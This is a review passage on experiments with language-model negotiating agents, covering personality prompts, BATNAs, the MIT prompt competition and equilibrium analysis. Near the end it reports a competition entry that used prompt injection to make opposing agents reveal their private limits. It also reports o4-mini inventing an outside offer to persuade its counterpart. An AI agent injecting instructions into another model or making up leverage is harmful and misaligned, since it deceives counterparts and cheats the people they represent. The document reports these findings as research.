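| Number of rounds | −0.223 | −0.136 |
| Joint utility | 0.118 | 0.054 |
| Reaching a deal | 0.052 | 0.065 |

Agreeable sellers conceded faster, finished sooner and got worse prices, but they were barely more likely to reach a deal. The correlation was 0.052, which is only just statistically significant with 1,499 conversations. Huang and Hadfi also report 50 correlations, and two or three of those would reach significance by chance alone. A buyer's extraversion correlated slightly more strongly with reaching a deal (0.072) than either side's agreeableness did.

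Huang and Hadfi measure joint utility as the product of the two sides' gains, rescaled so that it peaks when the price is halfway between their limits. This measure is higher when a fixed joint surplus is split more evenly, so the positive figure for joint utility does not mean that agreeable agents created more value.

Those limits weren't in the briefs either, so an agent had no way of knowing if it went past its own. Huang and Hadfi set them for scoring by assuming that the ZOPA covered 70 percent of the range between the buyer's target and the seller's listing price, which made every negotiation feasible. The experiment shows how a trait affects bargaining style, but it cannot show whether the trait helps an agent respect its BATNA.

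Noh and Chang's *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games* (2024) specified that both sides got nothing if they failed to reach a deal. Noh and Chang created ten versions of GPT-4 Turbo, each high or low on one personality trait, and paired every version with every other and with itself. The agents divided $100 in 1,000 games. In another 500, they divided ten apples, ten bananas and ten crepes. One side valued each apple at $1, each banana at $2 and each crepe at $3, while the other valued them at $3, $2 and $1. Splitting everything evenly gave each side $30, but both got $40 if each took all of its favourite item and half the bananas.

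The prompts told every agent to maximise its profit and never told it to cooperate, but the agents still agreed in 64.3 percent of the single-issue games and 89.0 percent of the multi-issue games. The game was easier than a typical BATNA role-play because each agent could see both sides' valuations and almost any division was better than nothing. An agent with an outside offer worth $35 would have had to refuse the even split of the fruit and crepes and look for the trade.

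Agreeable agents were better at avoiding impasses but gave away more. When a disagreeable agent reached a deal with an agreeable one in the $100 game, it got $67 on average if it made the opening offer and $59 if it responded. Agreeable agents could still earn more overall because they closed more deals. For example, an agent that gets $40 in 90 percent of its games would average $36, while one that gets $60 in 40 percent of them would average $24. Every impasse in this game is a mistake, so a trait that makes agents accept more offers will almost always look good.

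*Exploring Big Five Personality and AI Capability Effects in LLM-Simulated Negotiation Dialogues* (Cohen, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in Sotopia, a simulator of social situations in which characters pursue private goals. In the first experiment, two GPT-4o mini agents negotiated a price, each trying to get close to its own target. The researchers varied the agents' traits across ten scenarios and scored each of the 8,686 transcripts on scales such as goal completion, believability and financial benefit.

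Personality significantly affected goal completion, believability, knowledge gained and the overall score, with the most consistent effect on believability. Financial benefit is not among the significantly affected measures, so an agreeable agent can play its character more convincingly without making more money. The scores also don't measure whether an agreement is better than the agent's BATNA. A target price is what the agent hopes for, and missing it doesn't mean the agent should have walked away.

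Their second experiment has a similar problem. GPT-4o played both an AI hiring manager and a human candidate in 1,280 simulated job negotiations. Agreeable and extraverted candidates gave much more positive answers in questionnaires about the experience. But the points were zero-sum, so neither trait could help the two sides find a trade that benefited both. A warmer conversation may matter to a real job candidate, but the questionnaire answers don't measure whether the contract was better.

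### One trait in three kinds of task

Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) provide the clearest evidence that agreeableness can affect the deal rate, in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* They gave agents the same trait in three settings: teams of three writing software, teams of five developing research ideas, and pairs haggling over consumer products. They described the disagreeable agents as "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish" and with four similar adjectives, and used the opposite adjectives for the agreeable agents.

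On coding tasks, disagreeable teams argued much more, but the number of project milestones they completed fell significantly for only one of four models, Grok-3. On research tasks, milestones fell from 10.5 to 3.5 for GPT-4o and also fell substantially for Grok-3 and DeepSeek V3.1, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4. Keluskar and colleagues think the conversation affects code less because a program has to satisfy the same formal rules however rudely the agents talk to each other, while research ideas have no such check.

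The outcome of bargaining depends on whether one agent accepts the other's offer. Each cell below gives the share of 100 negotiations that ended in acceptance.

| Model | No added trait | Agreeable | Disagreeable | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 71% | 1% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 26% | 0% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 60% | 0% | 10% |

(A summary table in the same paper lists Claude's rate with no added trait as 40 percent.) A fourth model, Grok-3, reached no deals under any condition.

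The agreeable adjectives nearly doubled the deal rate for GPT-4o and Claude, which both made about 48 percent fewer deals without them. That reduction is close to the smallest effect that Jiang and Akçakır report for an explicit instruction, and much larger than the "marginal" influence they found for agreeableness. DeepSeek's increase was smaller and could be due to chance.

These results may be compatible. Keluskar and colleagues used seven strong adjectives for a single trait, while Huang and Hadfi mixed three adjectives for agreeableness with twelve for other traits, at random strengths. The deal rates in the new experiment also started low, which left them plenty of room to rise. "Marginal" is also ambiguous, since researchers use it both for small effects and for effects on the edge of statistical significance.

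More seriously, many of these adjectives are close to bargaining instructions. Telling an agent that it is very uncooperative amounts to telling it not to cooperate. Huang and Hadfi's adjectives include "generous" and "stingy", which directly suggest a price policy. Noh and Chang's agreeable agent "yields under conflict" and "defers", while their disagreeable agent is "competitive" and "stretches truth". Explicit instructions and implicit personality cues therefore differ less than their labels suggest.

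Keluskar and colleagues tested part of this problem with a neutral version of the disagreeable prompt. It described the agent as direct, candid and independent-minded, without words such as "cold" and "harsh". Agents given this prompt still reached fewer deals than agents with no added trait, but the drop was much smaller. GPT-4o, for example, agreed in 16 percent of negotiations, compared with 37 percent with no added trait and 1 percent under the hostile wording. So the hostile wording explains a large part of the original effect. A personality trait may not explain the rest, because the neutral prompt also described the agent as "skeptical of consensus", which could directly discourage it from agreeing.

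### Why faster concessions may not produce more valid agreements

*Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) measured concessions in a refund negotiation. Highly agreeable buyers gradually gave up more than 40 percent of a full refund, while disagreeable ones stayed below 10 percent for most of the conversation. Buyers prompted for openness or extraversion ended up conceding around 20 to 25 percent. The agreeable agents also resolved more cases.

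In a version of this example with a BATNA, the buyer could recover 70 percent of the price through their bank, and the seller would pay up to 85 percent to avoid the bank's involvement. Any refund between 70 and 85 percent is then better for both than going to the bank. A disagreeable buyer who still wants more than 90 percent misses the deal, but a buyer who comes down to 75 or 80 percent can reach a valid agreement. The agreeable buyer passes through the same range, but if the seller waits, the buyer may end up accepting 60 percent, 10 points less than they could recover through the bank.

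In this case, conceding faster helps up to a point and then hurts. How often it hurts depends on the seller. The agreeable buyer would look excellent against a seller that accepts the first offer below 85 percent, but a patient seller would expose the buyer's weakness. If the seller would never pay more than 65 percent, further concessions could produce only a false agreement.

Agents can also make concessions without accepting an offer. Keluskar and colleagues found that disagreeable GPT-4o agents moved off their opening offer in 90 percent of negotiations, almost as often as agents with no added trait (95 percent), yet they accepted only 1 percent of the time. DeepSeek agents moved less often when disagreeable, in 47 percent of negotiations instead of 88 percent. Counting concessions alone would have missed how rarely the disagreeable GPT-4o agents accepted, because they kept bargaining.

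To check whether the disagreeable prompt was simply an order to refuse, the researchers told another group of agents to keep making proposals but never accept one. Claude agents given this order ended negotiations on their first turn and never changed their offer, whereas disagreeable Claude agents changed theirs in 36 percent of negotiations. DeepSeek agents changed their offers more often under the order to refuse (87 percent) than under the disagreeable prompt. The two prompts therefore produced different behaviour, even though almost no agents made a deal under either.

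When there are several issues, concessions can also leave both sides worse off than no deal. In the earlier job example with BATNAs of 60 points, a candidate and a recruiter who meet halfway on both issues would each do better by walking away. An agreeable agent might find the trade that works if it asks about the other side's priorities, but it would not find it by agreeing to everything.

Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose a more systematic way to study such effects. They would vary each agent's warmth (its concern for the other side) and dominance (how firmly it pursues its own interests) in small steps. Many negotiation theories recommend being high on both, a combination people find hard to sustain.

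Their article presents a method and a research agenda but no new experiment. The human studies they discuss suggest that no single personality will be best in every negotiation. Barry and Friedman found that agreeableness and extraversion were liabilities when people divided a fixed amount, but not when they could create value through trades. Sinaceur and Tiedens found that expressing anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives. The value of a trait may therefore depend on the BATNA, which most of the experiments with language models have not varied.

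Vaccaro and Curhan expect agents to hold an assigned personality more consistently than people do, which is plausible because an agent starts each negotiation without fatigue or a grudge from the last one. They also acknowledge that raising warmth from 60 to 70 on their scale may not have the same effect as raising it from 70 to 80, and that results may differ between models. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude behaved differently under the same disagreeable prompt, which supports the second caveat. Cohen, Su and colleagues add that an agent may say it wants the best outcome for both sides and then score low on agreeableness in a questionnaire.

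Researchers could use a BATNA role-play to test personality and explicit instructions together. They could give the same model an agreeable personality, an instruction to find mutual gains, both or neither, and then raise one side's BATNA until there is no ZOPA. If an agreeable agent reaches more valid agreements while a ZOPA exists and still walks away once it disappears, the trait has improved its cooperation. If the agent keeps signing deals after that point, the prompt has mainly made it reluctant to refuse.

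## A competition between prompted negotiators

In February 2025, people from more than 40 countries entered an online competition at MIT with their own prompts for negotiating agents, whereas researchers wrote the personality prompts in most of the experiments above. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson et al., 2025) reports 180,098 negotiations between the competition's agents, including 115,836 in the final round.

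Of the competition's 278 entrants, 254 submitted an agent in the first round and 197 in the final. About 31 percent described their negotiation experience as considerable or extensive, and 19 percent had no background in computer science. Entrants could test their prompts in practice negotiations before submitting them, and they received feedback after the first round. Agents were judged on the value they claimed for themselves, the total value they created with their counterparts, the impression they left and the number of messages they needed.

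Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The organisers first instructed the model to pretend it knew nothing about negotiation and to take all its behaviour from the advice that followed. The model then received the role brief, which mentioned the option of walking away, and the entrant's prompt. The results therefore show how different prompts performed on one model, but provide little evidence of how cooperative that model is without instructions on how to bargain.

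### Four games and their alternatives

In the first round, agents negotiated the price of a used table. The final had three games, and each agent played every other agent twice in each game, once on each side.

| Game | Payoff without a deal | Average deal rate | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | No surplus | 75% | 9–96% |
| Used chair | No surplus | 68% | 40–86% |
| Job contract | 500 points each | 69% | 44–84% |
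| Rental contract | 500 points each | 63% | 39–87% |

In the chair game, a furniture store would sell the buyer a similar chair for $120 or buy the seller's for $40. The ZOPA therefore ran from $40 to $120, and the joint surplus was $80. The organisers scored each side by how much better the price was than the store's. In the job and rental games, the agents negotiated several terms at once, and one agent could earn at most 3,500 points.

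### Rating the prompts

Vaccaro and colleagues wanted to know whether warmth and dominance affect negotiations between agents as they do between people. They used another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, to rate how much each prompt emphasised each quality on a scale from 0 to 100. Warmth again meant concern for the other side, and dominance meant firmness in pursuing one's own interests. One of the researchers also rated a random fifth of the prompts, and their ratings agreed well with the model's (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect).

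The ratings describe the prompts, so they don't measure how warmly an agent behaved in the talks. The definition of dominance also includes techniques such as using one's BATNA and setting an opening anchor, so part of any benefit from dominance may come from competent bargaining advice.

A prompt could score high on both warmth and dominance. One called Therapist 2.0, which told the agent to build rapport and then use whatever it learned to get the best possible deal, scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance.

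### More deals, smaller shares

In the three final games, a prompt rated 10 points warmer had a deal rate roughly 2 percentage points higher. In the table game, the difference was about 4 percentage points. Dominance had no significant effect on the deal rate in any game.

The next table gives the estimated change in an agent's own payoff for each 10-point rise in its score. "All" includes negotiations that ended without a deal. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

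| Game | Warmth, all | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | +$1.20 | −$1.20 | (−$0.20) | (+$0.10) |
| Used chair | +$0.60 | (−$0.20) | +$0.60 | +$0.80 |
| Job contract | +22.3 points | −6.6 points | (+5.2 points) | +5.6 points |
| Rental contract | +45.2 points | −17.9 points | (−3.3 points) | (+2.0 points) |

Warm agents earned more on average in every game, although they tended to get less from each deal they made. According to the study's summary, dominant agents claimed more once a deal was reached, but that result is significant only for the chair and the job contract. The effects are also small, with warmth and dominance together explaining at most 1 percent of the variation in payoffs across negotiations.

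A higher deal rate can outweigh a smaller gain per deal, as with Noh and Chang's agreeable agents. Suppose a firm seller and a warm seller each play 100 chair negotiations, with $80 to split in every deal.

| Seller | Deals | Seller's gain per deal | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 60 | $44 | $26.40 | $21.60 |
| Warm | 80 | $36 | $28.80 | $35.20 |

The averages cover all 100 negotiations. The warm seller gives up $8 per deal, but its 20 extra deals more than make up for that. It would stay ahead with any gain above $33 per deal.

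The buyers gain much more from the seller's warmth than the seller does, and the competition has the same pattern. When Vaccaro and colleagues added the counterpart's scores to their analysis, they found that in all four games an agent's payoff rose more with its counterpart's warmth than with its own. In the rental game, for example, an agent's payoff rose by about 46 points for every 10 points of its own warmth and by 65 for every 10 points of its counterpart's.

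### Where the extra value came from

Warm agents also created more joint value in the job and rental games, but among completed deals, warmth had no significant effect on joint value. The overall difference therefore does not show that warm agents were better at finding trades across issues, although they did ask more questions.

A completed job contract was worth about 4,290 points to the two sides together, and most were within about 100 points of that. A failed negotiation was worth 1,000. If every negotiation had been worth one of these two amounts, an agent that reached a deal 44 percent of the time would have created about 2,450 points per negotiation, and one that did so 84 percent of the time about 3,760. The lowest and highest averages in the competition were close to these, at 2,457 and 3,772.

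The deal rate accounts for nearly all of this spread, and the same is true in the rental game. So the games distinguished agents by whether they reached deals, but barely by how well they traded. Vaccaro and colleagues instead interpret the spread as a sign of how much skill at finding mutual gains matters.

Much the same is true of the impression warm agents left. After each negotiation, the counterpart rated fairness, the relationship and its satisfaction with the outcome. In the chair game, 10 more points of warmth raised the average rating by about 0.05 across all negotiations but by only 0.002 among completed deals. Agents apparently gave good ratings to almost anyone they reached a deal with.

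### Did ruthless agents do worse?

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release about the study's publication in the journal PNAS, says that warm agents consistently outperformed cold and ruthless ones. Its main example is an agent called The Art of the Deal. The agent's prompt, which told it to win by any means, scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. Other agents often walked away from it.

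In one negotiation where the agent was the seller, the buyer offered $125, which was $5 more than the store charged. The agent would have gained $85 by accepting, more than the entire $80 surplus, but it demanded $140. The buyer went back down to $120, the agent still insisted on $140, and the buyer left.

Across all the agents, dominance did not significantly reduce the deal rate, and in the chair game it helped an agent as much as warmth did. The ruthless style seems to have been hurt more by its coldness than by its dominance. Therapist 2.0 also pressed its own interests hard, and MIT Sloan reports that it did well both at reaching deals and at claiming value.

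Many entrants apparently expected the opposite. The 157 who took part in both rounds wrote less warm and more dominant prompts, on average, after the first round's feedback.

Because entrants chose their own styles, a warm prompt may also have been better in other ways, such as giving clearer advice on when to accept. An agent called Loser, whose whole prompt told it to be the worst negotiator possible, scored 0 for both qualities and, in one negotiation, refused to sell the chair for less than $200. One entry can't explain the overall result, but it shows that a prompt with a low warmth score can be bad for other reasons. Vaccaro and Curhan later proposed varying warmth and dominance in controlled steps, which would deal with this problem.

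### Reasoning and prompt injection

The overall winner, NegoMate, used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before replying. The model had to analyse its role, rank its goals, set a walk-away threshold and plan its concessions, and keep all of this hidden from the other side. NegoMate earned the most points in the multi-issue games, and came second for the impression it left and third for value created.

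This kind of preparation can raise the deal rate if it helps an agent recognise an acceptable offer, but it can also lower it. In one negotiation over a chair, NegoMate was the seller and decided not to go below $100, although its alternative was worth only $40. It sold the chair for $100, but if the buyer had refused to pay more than $90, the two sides would have lost a deal worth $80 under the same plan.

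Two prompts can therefore differ in deal rate because one makes the model think longer, even if neither makes it more willing to cooperate. Many newer models reason before replying without being told to, so a prompt like NegoMate's would probably give them less of an advantage.

Another successful entry used prompt injection, which means writing text in a message that the other agent's model treats as an instruction. This got opponents to reveal private information about what they would accept. The entry ranked second for value claimed, but its opponents' ratings put it in the bottom 12 percent for the impression it left.

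In one negotiation, the buyer revealed that it would pay up to $120, and the seller immediately accepted that price. The seller gained $80, while the buyer did no better than it would have at the store. This sale adds as much to the deal rate as one at $80, where each side gains $40.

Injection could increase the number of deals, because private information is one reason negotiations fail and injection removes it. The increase would reflect how easily the other model can be tricked. The same prompt might therefore have a high deal rate against GPT-4o-mini and a much lower one against a model trained to resist such messages.

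### No test of walking away

All four games had a ZOPA, so every impasse was a missed opportunity. About a third of the negotiations in the final ended in impasse. The deal rate is more informative here than in a test that includes games without a ZOPA, because agents could not raise it by agreeing to deals when no ZOPA existed. They could still raise it by accepting prices worse than their alternatives.

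Therapist 2.0 benefited from such a mistake. As a seller, it got a buyer to pay $126 for the chair, $6 more than the store charged, by offering to include a small cushion. The scoring counted only the price, so the seller gained $86 and the buyer lost $6. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a larger mistake of this kind from another study, in which an agent bought an iPhone for $900 when its user had hoped to spend $500.

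Vaccaro and colleagues don't report how many deals left someone worse off, but their figures for the table game suggest that the chair sale wasn't the only one. Agents in the table game reached a deal 75 percent of the time and gained an average of $37.34, counting failed talks as zero. That is about $50 per side in each completed deal, or a joint surplus of about $100. If every price had been inside the ZOPA, each side would have gained between $0 and $100, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, could not have exceeded $50. The actual standard deviation was about $63, so some recorded prices must have been outside the ZOPA, either because agents accepted bad terms or because the program misread the price.

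Without infeasible episodes, the competition cannot show whether warm agents are better at finding good deals or more reluctant to end the talks without one. Adding such episodes could change who wins. Suppose the two sellers in the earlier example play another 100 negotiations in which the store will pay the seller $130, so no price suits both sides. The firm seller walks away every time. The warm seller agrees to $120 in 30 of the negotiations and loses $10 each time. Over all 200 negotiations, the warm seller gains $2,580 in total, less than the firm seller's $2,640.

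The benefit of warmth also depends on how many points an agent gets without a deal. In the rental game, each side averaged about 2,735 points from a deal and got 500 from an impasse, so an extra deal was worth more than 2,200 points to an agent. If an impasse had been worth 2,500 points, an extra deal would have added only about 235. Assuming warmth had the same effects on deals and shares as in the competition, warm agents would then have lost more from their smaller shares than they gained from their extra deals.

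That assumption may be wrong. Jared Curhan, who co-wrote the study, suggests in an interview with Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if treated coldly. Better alternatives could therefore make warmth more important for reaching a deal while making each deal less valuable. The organisers kept the alternatives fixed within each game, so their results can't show which effect is stronger.

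## Dividing items when each side has an outside offer

The MIT competition ranked agents by how well they did against whoever happened to enter. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues (2025) instead asked which ways of bargaining would survive if everyone could switch to whatever worked best.

### The game

The game extends a classic one in which two players divide a set of items that they value differently. It adds an outside offer for each player, which serves as their BATNA, and a discount that makes a deal worth less the longer it takes.

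In an invented example, Ana and Ben have to divide a lamp, a rug and two identical chairs, and each knows only their own row of the table.

| | Lamp | Rug | Each chair | Everything | Outside offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 75 |
| Ben | 20 | 20 | 30 | 100 | 25 |

Of the twelve possible divisions, only the six that give Ana the lamp could beat her outside offer, because without it she can get at most 50 points. Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10 percent.

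| Ana gets | Ben gets | Points now (Ana, Ben) | Points one round later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Rug, two chairs | 50, 80 | 45, 72 |
| Lamp, one chair | Rug, one chair | 60, 50 | 54, 45 |
| Lamp, two chairs | Rug | 70, 20 | 63, 18 |
| Lamp, rug | Two chairs | 80, 60 | 72, 54 |
| Lamp, rug, one chair | One chair | 90, 30 | 81, 27 |
| Everything | Nothing | 100, 0 | 90, 0 |

At first, two divisions, 80–60 and 90–30, give both players more than walking away. If the outside offers keep their full value, the 80–60 division is worth only 72 to Ana after one round of delay, and she can get 75 elsewhere. The 90–30 division, now worth 81 and 27, is still better for both players than walking away. After another round it is worth 72.9 and 24.3, and the ZOPA is empty.

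Delay therefore removes the best division first and leaves the lopsided one. A designer could easily overlook that this depends on how fast the outside offers shrink. If they shrink at the same rate as the deal, the same two divisions beat walking away in every round, and delay just leaves both players with less.

The 90–30 division also fails a common test of fairness called envy-freeness, which requires that neither player would rather have the other's share. Ben values his one chair at 30 and Ana's share at 70, so he envies her. The 80–60 division is envy-free. So is the 60–50 division, but Ana should refuse it because her outside offer is worth 15 points more to her.

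### Treating each model as a strategy

Smithline and colleagues treat each prompted model as a single strategy, meaning a rule that determines how to play from a description of the bargaining situation. They tested nine language model variants. Smithline's *Research* page lists the other players as three simple rules representing extreme attitudes to negotiation and a policy learned through reinforcement learning. The analysis has four steps.

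1. Pair the strategies with each other, play many negotiations with different settings, and average the payoffs. The result is a table of what each strategy earns against every other.
2. Treat that table as a larger game, in which the only decision is which strategy to use.
3. Find the equilibria of the larger game. An equilibrium is a mix of strategies in which nobody could earn more by switching alone.
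4. Measure how the strategies perform in those equilibria.

To estimate uncertainty, the researchers used bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the recorded games many times and repeating the calculation on each.

An invented example shows why this can lead to a different conclusion than a deal rate. Both players have an outside offer of 30. A Flexible agent accepts any deal worth more than 30. A Tough agent demands nearly everything and never gives way. A Selective agent accepts only a fairly even division. Each cell gives the payoff of the agent named on the left.

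| | Against Flexible | Against Selective | Against Tough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 60 | 60 | 35 |
| Selective | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Tough | 75 | 30 | 30 |

If every agent is Flexible, every negotiation ends in a deal and each agent earns 60. An agent who switches to Tough would earn 75, so the regret of playing Flexible in that group is 15. If Flexible and Tough are the only choices, agents have a reason to switch to Tough until three-quarters of them are Tough, when both strategies earn 41.25. By then, the deal rate has fallen from 100 percent to about 44 percent, and welfare (the total payoff of a pair) has fallen from 120 to 82.5.

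Selective agents can prevent this by refusing Tough agents' offers. Tough earns only 30 against them, so in a group of Flexible and Selective agents, nobody gains by switching to Tough as long as at least a third of the group is Selective. But a Selective agent scores worse than a Flexible one on most of the measures described so far. When it meets a Tough agent, it turns down a valid agreement worth 35 and takes 30 instead, which also lowers its deal rate.

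Adding Selective doesn't guarantee a good outcome, though, because the game then has both a cooperative equilibrium and an uncooperative one. The uncooperative one is still the mix of one-quarter Flexible and three-quarters Tough, since a lone Selective agent would earn only 37.5 in it.

The people who deploy the models, rather than the models themselves, choose between strategies, so an equilibrium is best understood as a prediction about which prompted models people would keep using, given the available ones. The equilibrium could change if a new strategy became available.

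### Which models held up

In the equilibria that Smithline and colleagues found, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best balance of welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. According to Smithline's page, which summarises a longer version of the paper, the models that did best for themselves also tended to do best on the social measures. This strong correlation is evidence against the idea that an agent must bargain badly for its user to be cooperative.

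A negotiator should sometimes give in to a tough opponent. If Ana insists on everything except one chair, Ben should take the chair, because it is worth 30 to him and his outside offer is worth only 25. If she insists on everything, he should leave. An agent that always gives in and an agent that always walks out would each get one of these cases wrong.

Smithline and colleagues also gave the models increasing levels of strategic guidance and looked for the level at which each model made the fewest blatant mistakes. In the furniture game, Ana would make such a mistake if she accepted 60 points when her outside offer is worth 75, proposed that division herself, or walked away from an offer worth 80. She could avoid all three without knowing anything about Ben. The researchers found that adding guidance reduced blatant mistakes, so some play that looks uncooperative may come from confusion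 about the game. But because each model got the level of guidance that suited it, the ranking is weaker evidence of how the same models would play with a plain brief.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and o3-mini from early 2025, and later results are more mixed. In 2026, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* tested more than 30 models in over 5,000 games, including one about dividing items. More capable agents raised the joint payoff but also extracted more from weaker opponents, and the shift from fair to exploitative play occurred within the capability range of current frontier models. Both effects can occur together, as when Ana and Ben move from the 60–50 division to the 90–30 one, which raises their total from 110 to 120 but leaves Ben with 20 less.

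The ranking of companies doesn't seem stable either. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), models bargained over a price, with 120 games in each role against six possible opponents. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents as both buyer and seller. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the second-highest score as a seller but did badly as a buyer. This game was simpler, with no items to trade, so the result doesn't refute the earlier finding about Gemini, but it does suggest that a weakness found in one set of models and opponents may not generalize to another.

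### Leverage and the price of a house

An agent that rejects deals worse than its BATNA may still not bargain harder when that alternative improves. *LLM Rationalis?* tested this with a house sale and concluded that models fix on the extremes of the zone of possible agreement regardless of their leverage.

The comparison with people came from *Language of Bargaining* (Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues, 2023), which paired participants as buyer and seller of a house listed at $240,000. The buyer's limit was $235,000 and the seller's was $225,000. Each participant earned a bonus of $1 for every $1,000 by which the price beat their limit, up to $10, and no bonus without a deal. Pairs who talked over an audio call reached a deal 97.2 percent of the time, while pairs who could only exchange numbers did so 90 percent of the time. The average price was just under $230,000 in both groups, almost exactly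 the middle of the ZOPA.

*LLM Rationalis?* ran the same sale with four small OpenAI models, each bargaining against a copy of itself 100 times. The table gives median prices.

| | Conversation | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $228,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |

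At $225,000, the buyer gets the entire surplus. The price was this low partly because several of the models, when selling, revealed their minimum early, against instructions. A buyer who knows the seller will take $225,000 has little reason to offer more. Heddaya's participants would have forfeited their earnings for the same disclosure.

The study also reports that people "anchor" near the midpoint while the models' buyers anchor at $225,000, but this is easy to misread. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

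y(x) = d + b · tanh(ax − c)

Here x is the turn and y is the offer. The value of a sets how fast the offers move, b is half the distance they cover, c shifts the curve in time, and d is the curve's centre, which is the anchor. A buyer whose curve runs from $220,000 to $240,000 therefore has an anchor of $230,000, despite opening $10,000 lower. Heddaya and colleagues recorded early offers from $170,000 to $270,000, so people didn't necessarily open near the middle.

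The researchers then changed the bargaining power in six scenarios by rewriting the briefs to give one or both sides better or worse alternatives and more or less time pressure. These are the median prices, in thousands of dollars, when the agents also had a description of the house and recent sales nearby.

| Scenario | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
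| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |
| Both strong | 230.0 | 233.8 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| Both weak | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano fit the conclusion well. One nearly always sold at the bottom of the ZOPA and the other at the top. The o4-mini results are odder, since a weak seller got $8,700 more than a strong one. GPT-4.1-mini fits less neatly. Its weak buyers paid $3,800 more than its strong buyers, as expected, and two of its six medians were exactly at the midpoint.

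For GPT-4.1-mini, the description of the house affected the price more than leverage did. Without the description, the median price fell to $225,000 in all six scenarios, a drop of $5,000 to $8,800.

### What the briefs said about leverage

The briefs may explain some of this. Both sellers have the same minimum price, $225,000, even though the strong seller's brief describes high demand and a recent visit from a serious buyer, while the weak seller's describes a recession and a wish to sell "come what may". Both buyers can pay up to $235,000, even though the strong buyer has a few similar houses to choose from, while the weak buyer has children, a cramped apartment and no other leads.

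In Sebenius's terms, a better alternative should change the reservation value, but here it doesn't. The brief doesn't include what the other interested buyer would pay, so we can't work out what price a strong seller should get. The weak seller also has conflicting instructions, to sell whatever happens and to refuse anything below $225,000.

Both buyers' briefs also name $225,000 as the target price, which could partly explain why an agent opens there and refuses to move. The target can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4.1-nano kept selling at $235,000 with the same target in the buyer's brief. Heddaya's human buyers had a lower target, $220,000, and still settled around the middle.

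No people took part in the six power scenarios, so the experiment can't show that people would have responded better to these briefs, and other research gives some reason to doubt it. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, gave people full information about what both sides would get without a deal. Under Nash's rule, if two people are dividing $100 and one side's fallback improves by $20, that side's share should rise by $10. Participants responded only about half as much as theory predicted. Wong's employers also didn't get a larger share from having a better alternative when neither side knew the other's alternative.

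*LLM Rationalis?* also concludes that better models don't negotiate better, but its four small models from one company are weak evidence for that. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* tested nine models from three companies and found that the flagship models captured 98.9 percent of the available surplus before discounting, compared with 91.0 percent for the weakest group. The flagship models signed no money-losing contracts, while the weakest group signed them in 19.2 percent of negotiations.

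### Using an alternative or obeying it

An agent can use its BATNA only as a limit, refusing any deal that is worse, or it can use the BATNA to decide what to ask for. Using it only as a limit may be the right approach in a simple price negotiation, though it can seem cruder.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, argued that an outside option should not affect the deal unless the bargainer would really leave to take it. For example, two equally patient people might split $100 evenly if neither had an outside offer. If one of them then gets an outside offer of $30, Nash's rule, with the offer as the disagreement point, gives that person $65. But leaving with $30 is worse than accepting $50, so the threat to leave is not credible and the even split should stand. If the offer is $60, the threat is credible and the other side has to match it, so the split is 60–40,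 whereas Nash's rule would predict 80–20. In their experiment with people, the prediction based on credible threats performed well against the one based on Nash's rule.

An agent that only obeys its limit would produce the same pattern. Its price would stay the same until the alternative became better than the usual deal, then rise just enough to match it. A flat price is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't understand its leverage, at least while the alternative is worse than the deal on the table. This reasoning is a weaker defense of the prices in *LLM Rationalis?*, because its briefs changed time pressure along with the alternatives, and a side that can wait should get a better deal.

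Language models can respond to bargaining leverage. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, both sides saw a number for how much each would lose by waiting. These announced levels of patience explained 90 percent of the variation that the experiment's design produced in how the surplus was split. The models were newer and the prompts gave them the payoff formulas, so it isn't clear whether ability or clearer instructions made the difference. Patience is a different source of leverage from a BATNA, but the result makes it hard to argue that language models in general ignore their bargaining position.

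In the basic house sale, o4-mini invented a BATNA 7 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for people. The model could evidently cite an alternative to persuade the other side, even though its prices in the power scenarios bore little relation to the alternatives in its brief.

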